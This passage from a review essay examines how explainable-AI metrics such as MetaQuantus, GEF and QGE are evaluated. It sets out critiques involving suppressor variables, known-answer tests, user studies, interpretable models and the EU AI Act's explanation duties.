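Hedström and colleagues checked whether their results depended on their choice of networks or explanation methods. Four localisation metrics had similar strengths and weaknesses on a conventional image network and on two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Changing the set of explanation methods also had little effect on MC. However, all the experiments used image classifiers and attribution methods. Anyone working with text models or tables of loan applications would have to rerun the tests. For models that predict a quantity instead of a class, someone would first have to define what counts as a minor change.

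Hedström and colleagues also say that a reliable metric may not be valid. In their ImageNet results, for example, the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed had an average MC of 0.697, almost as high as the top scorer, Pixel-Flipping. Yet this test can reward noisy explanations, which is why Hedström later helped to repair it. Its high MC shows that it responds fairly consistently, but doesn't show that the explanations it scores well are good.

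Another experiment is easy to overinterpret for the same reason. Researchers had long asked whether metrics in the same category measure the same thing, and earlier studies had found low correlations between faithfulness metrics. Hedström and colleagues instead correlated the metrics' four component scores, and found more similarity within categories than between them, though with wide variation. This means only that metrics in a category tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. For example, two faithfulness metrics could both be unstable under noise and still score every heatmap differently.

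### Does the explanation shift with the model?

MetaQuantus can expose an unreliable metric but does not provide a better one. In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose a general measure, despite the earlier reluctance to add another metric. They argue that existing evaluations are fragmented and hard to calibrate. For example, robustness tests require an explanation to change little and randomisation tests require it to change a lot, so someone has to decide how much change counts as a little or a lot.

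Their measure, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), replaces these separate demands with a single one, that the explanation should shift in line with the model. In outline, it works like this:

1. Perturb the system and measure how far the model's function shifts.
2. Measure how far the explanation shifts under the same perturbation.
3. Compare the two. The better they match, the more faithful the explanation.

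Suppose three perturbations change a model slightly, moderately and severely. A faithful heatmap should also change slightly, moderately and severely. The heatmap of a method that only traces edges might not change at all, so it would not match the changes in the model. This comparison doesn't require anyone to set a threshold for how large any single change should be.

The shifts are hard to measure because equal changes to an input can have unequal effects on the output. In the earlier one-feature example, where the output levels off at 1, moving the input from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, but moving it from 2 to 3 changes nothing. Hedström and colleagues say that earlier evaluations ignore this nonlinearity, both in models and in explanations. GEF accounts for it using differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. *Explaining4.0* describes GEF as a way to correct simplifying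 assumptions, such as that a model is roughly linear or that a perturbation always has the same effect. The team also built a more efficient version, Fast-GEF.

GEF applies to many kinds of explanation beyond the heatmaps that MetaQuantus covered. Hedström and colleagues ran it on text, images and tables, comparing local linear approximations, pictures that show what parts of a network respond to, explanations written by language models, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people may find easier to interpret. A common scale for such different explanations would be useful, because most older metrics need an importance score for every input feature.

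But a good match does not guarantee a correct explanation. Suppose a method returned Gradient's scores with every sign reversed, so that evidence for a class appeared as evidence against it. Whenever the model changed, these scores would move exactly as far as Gradient's, so comparing distances alone could not distinguish the two methods.

### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) presents the other new approach, which is based on reversal. It starts from the problem that a quality score is hard to interpret on its own. Two explanations of different images might have the same Pixel-Flipping score, even though one is better than most possible explanations of its image and the other is only average.

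The usual solution is to compare an explanation with a random one. Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend including a random explanation to check that a metric behaves well. But a single random explanation may happen to be unusually good or bad, and averaging over many takes longer. Eiras-Franco and colleagues use the inverse instead, which gives the highest score to the feature that had the lowest, the second highest to the feature that had the second lowest, and so on. If the original scores are 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0, the inverse is 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. The quality gap estimate, or QGE, is then:

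QGE = quality of the explanation − quality of its inverse

A large positive gap suggests that the explanation is much better than average, and a negative gap suggests that it is worse than average. A gap near zero suggests that the order of the features hardly matters. Over all possible explanations of an input, the gaps must average zero, because replacing an explanation with its inverse only changes the gap's sign. Researchers need to test whether better explanations get larger gaps.

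Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested this on two small datasets, with 10 and 9 features. Their version of Pixel-Flipping depends only on the order of the features, so they could score every distinct explanation of each input, 3,628,800 for the first dataset and 362,880 for the second. On the 10-feature dataset, QGE put 85% of pairs in the same order as the original metric. Matching this with random explanations took more than six of them, which means running the metric at least eight times, while QGE runs it twice. On another measure of rank agreement, five or six random explanations were enough. The drawback of QGE is that it orders the remaining 15% of pairs differently from the original metric.

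On images, QGE's advantage depended on how finely the explanation divided the picture. When each score covered a block of 32 by 32 pixels on ImageNet, QGE improved the rank correlation with the original metric by 0.11 to 0.15 over a single random explanation, depending on the network. With a score for every pixel, the improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04. The smaller figure may be more relevant for the many heatmaps that have a score for every pixel.

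They also used the MetaQuantus tests to see whether QGE made metrics more reliable. On the clothing pictures, Pixel-Flipping had an MC of 0.579 when compared with one random explanation and 0.801 when compared with the inverse. The improvement came mainly from a better response to disruption. The randomness of the baseline could explain part of the gap. But ordinary Pixel-Flipping had scored only 0.573 and 0.649 on the two tests in the 2023 benchmark, although it had more explanation methods to rank there. Two localisation metrics barely changed, from 0.599 to 0.598 and from 0.585 to 0.587.

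QGE helped least with Faithfulness Correlation, where users most need it. It raised the rank correlation by only about 0.01 compared with a single random explanation, while the gain for two other faithfulness metrics was about 0.28. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute this to the metric's instability, since its score for the same explanation can vary from run to run, and subtracting the inverse's score does not remove that variation. QGE also doesn't work with the usual complexity metrics, because the inverse contains the same numbers in a different order, so the difference between the two scores is always zero.

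## Objections: whether such tests can justify trust, oversight or legal claims

Four papers discuss or use Hedström's work by name. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) objects to the assumptions behind MetaQuantus and reports its own test of metrics from Quantus. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) also tests Quantus metrics, without criticising the library. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites Quantus as an example of a framework that mostly measures secondary qualities such as robustness, not correctness. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) says that Quantus has trouble aligning explanations with human judgement. The other critics, who include doctors, a legal scholar and researchers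 who run user studies, address the general approach, and some of them wrote before Quantus existed.

### A consistent metric can be consistently wrong

Hedström and colleagues admit that a reliable metric may not be valid. Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that faithfulness metrics are systematically wrong. Their argument concerns suppressor variables, features that improve a prediction although they are statistically unrelated to the target.

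In their simplest example, a model predicts a target *y* from two features. The feature *x*₂ is unrelated to *y*, and the other feature is *x*₁ = *y* − *x*₂. The best model is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which equals *y* exactly. If *y* is 5 and *x*₂ is 3, then *x*₁ is 2. The Gradient method gives both features a score of 1. A faithfulness test that replaces *x*₂ with 0 lowers the output from 5 to 2, so it favours explanations that mark *x*₂ as important, even though *x*₂ alone can't predict *y*. The test also creates a combination that can't occur, because a real change in *x*₂ would also change *x*₁ and leave the output at 5.

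Haufe and colleagues give the medical example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that older patients are more at risk. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to sex might be using it to judge applicants, or might be removing its effect from another feature. The importance scores don't distinguish these cases. Haufe and colleagues report that Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP all give importance to suppressors, such as age in the medical example, and they list Pixel-Flipping as having the same fault.

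Hedström's papers offer a partial reply. She and her co-authors want an explanation to match the model, not the task, and the model in the example does use *x*₂. This is a good answer for a developer who wants to know what the model computes, but a poor one for the climate scientist in the earlier study, who wants to learn about the climate. A network could use temperatures in the North Atlantic only to cancel out natural variation elsewhere, and a perfectly faithful heatmap would still highlight the North Atlantic.

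Nobody knows how often this happens. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. Haufe and colleagues recommend defining what an explanation should tell its user, then testing methods on artificial data where the answer is known. They would use Quantus only afterwards, to improve qualities such as robustness. They also point to Pattern, a method from Haufe's earlier work, which relates each feature separately to the model's output and so gives *x*₂ a score of 0.

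### Tests with known answers and fake explanations

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested metrics on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes/no questions about single pixels. Anyone can follow the path and see which pixels the tree used. They trained one tree on pictures of circles, squares and crosses against a black background, and another on the same kinds of shapes against textured backgrounds. They then used Quantus to score the trees' own explanations on 2,000 images each:

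| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these metrics are not reliable enough for real use, but the scores they expected from a reliable metric are questionable. A decision tree shows which pixels it used, but not how much each one mattered. The team weighted the pixels by how well each question had separated the training images, which may not match how much each pixel affects the output for a particular image. Even a valid correlation metric could therefore score below 1. Region Perturbation measures how far the output falls, so its best possible value depends on the model, and 0.22 may be close to it. The drop in Faithfulness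 Correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 on textured backgrounds is harder to dismiss, since these are closer to real photographs. The team attributes the drop to replacing pixels with fillers, which creates images unlike any the tree was trained on.

They also object that MetaQuantus requires users to accept its assumptions about how a good metric behaves, although other researchers have proposed different ones. The choice of test affects which metric looks best. On ImageNet, MetaQuantus ranked Pixel-Flipping first and Faithfulness Correlation last. With the trees, Faithfulness Correlation scored higher than Region Perturbation, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues consider similar to Pixel-Flipping.

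Stassin and colleagues tested metrics on fake explanations, so they didn't need a true one for comparison. They made heatmaps from random noise, an edge-detecting filter, and a bright spot in the centre of the image. None of these depends on the network, so a good faithfulness metric should rank them below real methods. They compared the fakes with nine real methods, using 14 metrics and 2,000 images from each of two datasets. No faithfulness metric ranked all three fakes consistently badly. One metric ranked the bright spot first on one dataset and last on the other. Pixel-Flipping ranked random noise well on one network, ResNet-50, possibly because changing scattered pixels disrupts a network more than changing a solid patch does.

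This is the best evidence for the objection, because Pixel-Flipping was the most reliable metric in Hedström's ImageNet tests. A user who followed the Quantus guidelines and also scored a random explanation could have noticed that the metric favoured noise, but that wouldn't have given them a better metric.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows that a better test is sometimes possible. The researchers explained a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, then removed the regions ranked most important first and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. When they painted the regions black, a random order scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, where lower is better. When they instead left the regions out of the transformer's input entirely, which needs no filler, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods both scored 0.336. Those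 two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, had the lowest scores with both kinds of removal, although their order changed. The study covered only one model and one task, but it suggests that some of the trouble comes from crude fillers and that researchers can fix it.

Other critics doubt that any test can settle the matter. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four pictures in a mosaic and measured whether an explanation gave its positive scores to the pictures of the right class. Their metrics ranked methods fairly consistently across ImageNet mosaics, with agreement between 0.49 and 0.85, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. But an explanation that marked a single pixel in the right picture would get a perfect score without being useful. Fresz and colleagues write that "the entire framework remains shaky" because researchers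 use metrics to check explanations and further tests to check metrics, with no ground truth at any level.

One could reply on Hedström's behalf that even a shaky framework can rule out bad metrics. A metric that scores noise above every real explanation method is bad, whatever the true explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that tests metrics for language models' written reasoning, similarly recommends that researchers work out what each metric measures and where it fails instead of looking for one universal score. This supports MetaQuantus's approach over the more ambitious Generalised Explanation Faithfulness.

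### Whether better scores help people

Even a valid metric would measure only the match between an explanation and a model. Trust also depends on what people do with the explanation. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw how confident the classifier was, and some also saw a heatmap.

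On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people who saw heatmaps were correct up to 88.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score. On photographs of dog breeds, people who saw heatmaps did worse than a rule that accepted the label whenever the classifier was confident enough. The rule was correct 81.1% of the time.

The team also calculated how well three automatic scores for heatmaps tracked people's accuracy. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. This is weaker evidence against Hedström than it seems, because the team calculated the scores only for photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, and all three were localisation scores, which are higher when a heatmap highlights the object. Faithfulness metrics might track people's accuracy better.

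A more damaging result from the same study is that heatmaps unrelated to the classifier were about as useful as real ones. One group saw heatmaps from a program that only finds the most eye-catching object in a picture. Over a mix of ordinary and deliberately manipulated ImageNet pictures, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people with GradCAM and 72.4% for people with no heatmap. Given these results, it is hard to see how a more faithful heatmap would have helped much. Three similar pictures from the training data were more useful than any heatmap, raising accuracy to 76.1%.

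Examples also did well in Chen and colleagues' study of tables and short texts. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), they were the only type of explanation that improved people's overall performance.

More recent studies have mostly tested explanations in words. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made participants significantly more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none.

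*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that explanations improved appropriate reliance (following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain came from following correct advice more often, and the study warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

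These results come from comparing an explanation with no explanation, or one wording with another, rather than faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, so they can't show that Hedström's tests are useless. But they do weaken the assumption that explanations should strengthen trust. An explanation that makes people more confident but no more accurate produces unwarranted trust, and even a faithful explanation could do this.

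*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports the conclusions of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, that tried to combine the two kinds of evaluation. The participants distinguished reliance, which researchers can observe, from trust, for which they knew of no distinct measure. They complained that many studies of explanations never involve people. But they also wanted researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users, which is close to Hedström's position. This order makes sense because a user study of an unfaithful explanation might only show how persuasive it is. It also means that researchers should still test an explanation with users after it gets a good Quantus score.

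### Whether to explain finished models at all

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, rejects relying on explanations of opaque models for important decisions. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She argues that a model people can read directly is often just as accurate. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

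For tables with a few meaningful features, Rudin's argument remains strong. A lender that can get the same accuracy from a short list of rules has little reason to train an opaque model and then test explanations of it. The argument is less useful for photographs or long texts, where a few readable rules can't match the accuracy of an opaque model.

Simple models also need to be interpreted with care. Haufe and colleagues point out that a reader could misunderstand why *x*₂ is in the model *x*₁ + *x*₂, even though a model can't be more readable than that. Models that build an explanation into a complex network need testing too. Fresz and colleagues tested one such design, B-cos, whose heatmaps come from the network's own weights. It did well on their main metric but also highlighted the upper left corner of images, apparently for reasons unrelated to their content. Hedström could cite this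 in her defence, since testing exposed a fault that the design had not prevented.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that doctors should rely on careful validation of a model's results, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data. They doubt that current explanation methods can justify trust in a decision about an individual patient. The breast MRI study illustrates their point. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the heatmaps made for a particular class highlighted the lesion, which could reassure a doctor. But a doctor would learn much more from the model's test results, since it classified only 57% of the scans correctly and found only 53% of the malignant cases.

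Validation can miss a problem when the test data share it. Haufe and colleagues mention that Lapuschkin, one of Hedström's regular co-authors, and others used explanations while investigating a model that had learned to rely on a watermark. If the same watermark appears in the test images, the model's accuracy will look fine. A heatmap can suggest where to look, and a developer can then remove the watermark and count the errors. Explanations can be much less reliable for this use, because a misleading heatmap only wastes some of the developer's time.

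Hedström's work on steering language models already follows Ghassemi's advice, because its method, MERA, intervenes only after improving accuracy on a separate set of questions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly describe the role the system played and the main elements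 of the decision. The right covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure.

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. As the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

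Neither article mentions attribution methods or faithfulness scores. Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless see a strong need for standard metrics to show that explanations meet legal requirements, and they cite Hedström's work as evidence that researchers can currently manipulate comparisons between methods. They want separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance, with metrics that are hard to manipulate. They also have a commercial interest in the subject, since Sankarapu co-founded Arya.ai, which sells explainability software. The paper names his own method, DL-Backtrace, as one of the few that can handle several kinds of data at once. Companies like his would benefit if the law required tested explanations, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

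A standard metric could help with Article 13, where the developer and the organisation using the system both want it to work. A hospital could ask for a faithfulness score along with the error rates and repeat the test on its own scans. But a developer might satisfy the article with clear instructions and no heatmaps.

### When the explainer has something to hide

Article 86 is harder, because the person asking for an explanation may want to challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg (2022), in *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts*, argue that explanations of finished models are unsuitable for such cases. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to overturn the refusal. There are several explanation methods, each with its own settings, and no agreed correct answer, so the bank can choose whichever defensible explanation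 makes it look best. If one method emphasises race and another emphasises previous debts, the applicant will probably see only the second.

The Mean Resilience Rank, from the project that Höhne led, partly answers this objection, because it would expose a bank that had picked a convenient setting for its tests. A regulator could go further and fix the method, settings and metric in advance, but the bank would still control the model. Haufe and colleagues cite studies in which researchers manipulated explanation methods into giving arbitrary results, and if the procedure were fixed, a dishonest bank would know exactly which one it had to manipulate.

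Calculating a faithfulness score also requires running the bank's model many times, which the applicant can't do. An independent auditor with access to the model could, but could also change the applicant's race in the data and see whether the decision changes. This test needs no heatmap, although it would miss discrimination through features that stand in for race, such as an address.

The Dagstuhl participants include faithfulness and stability among the most important measures for auditors, but they also point out that such measures leave out much of fairness. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, so nobody has complete data for judging its decisions. An applicant might also reasonably object to how the bank decided, or to how little it told them, and a faithfulness score is irrelevant to both complaints.
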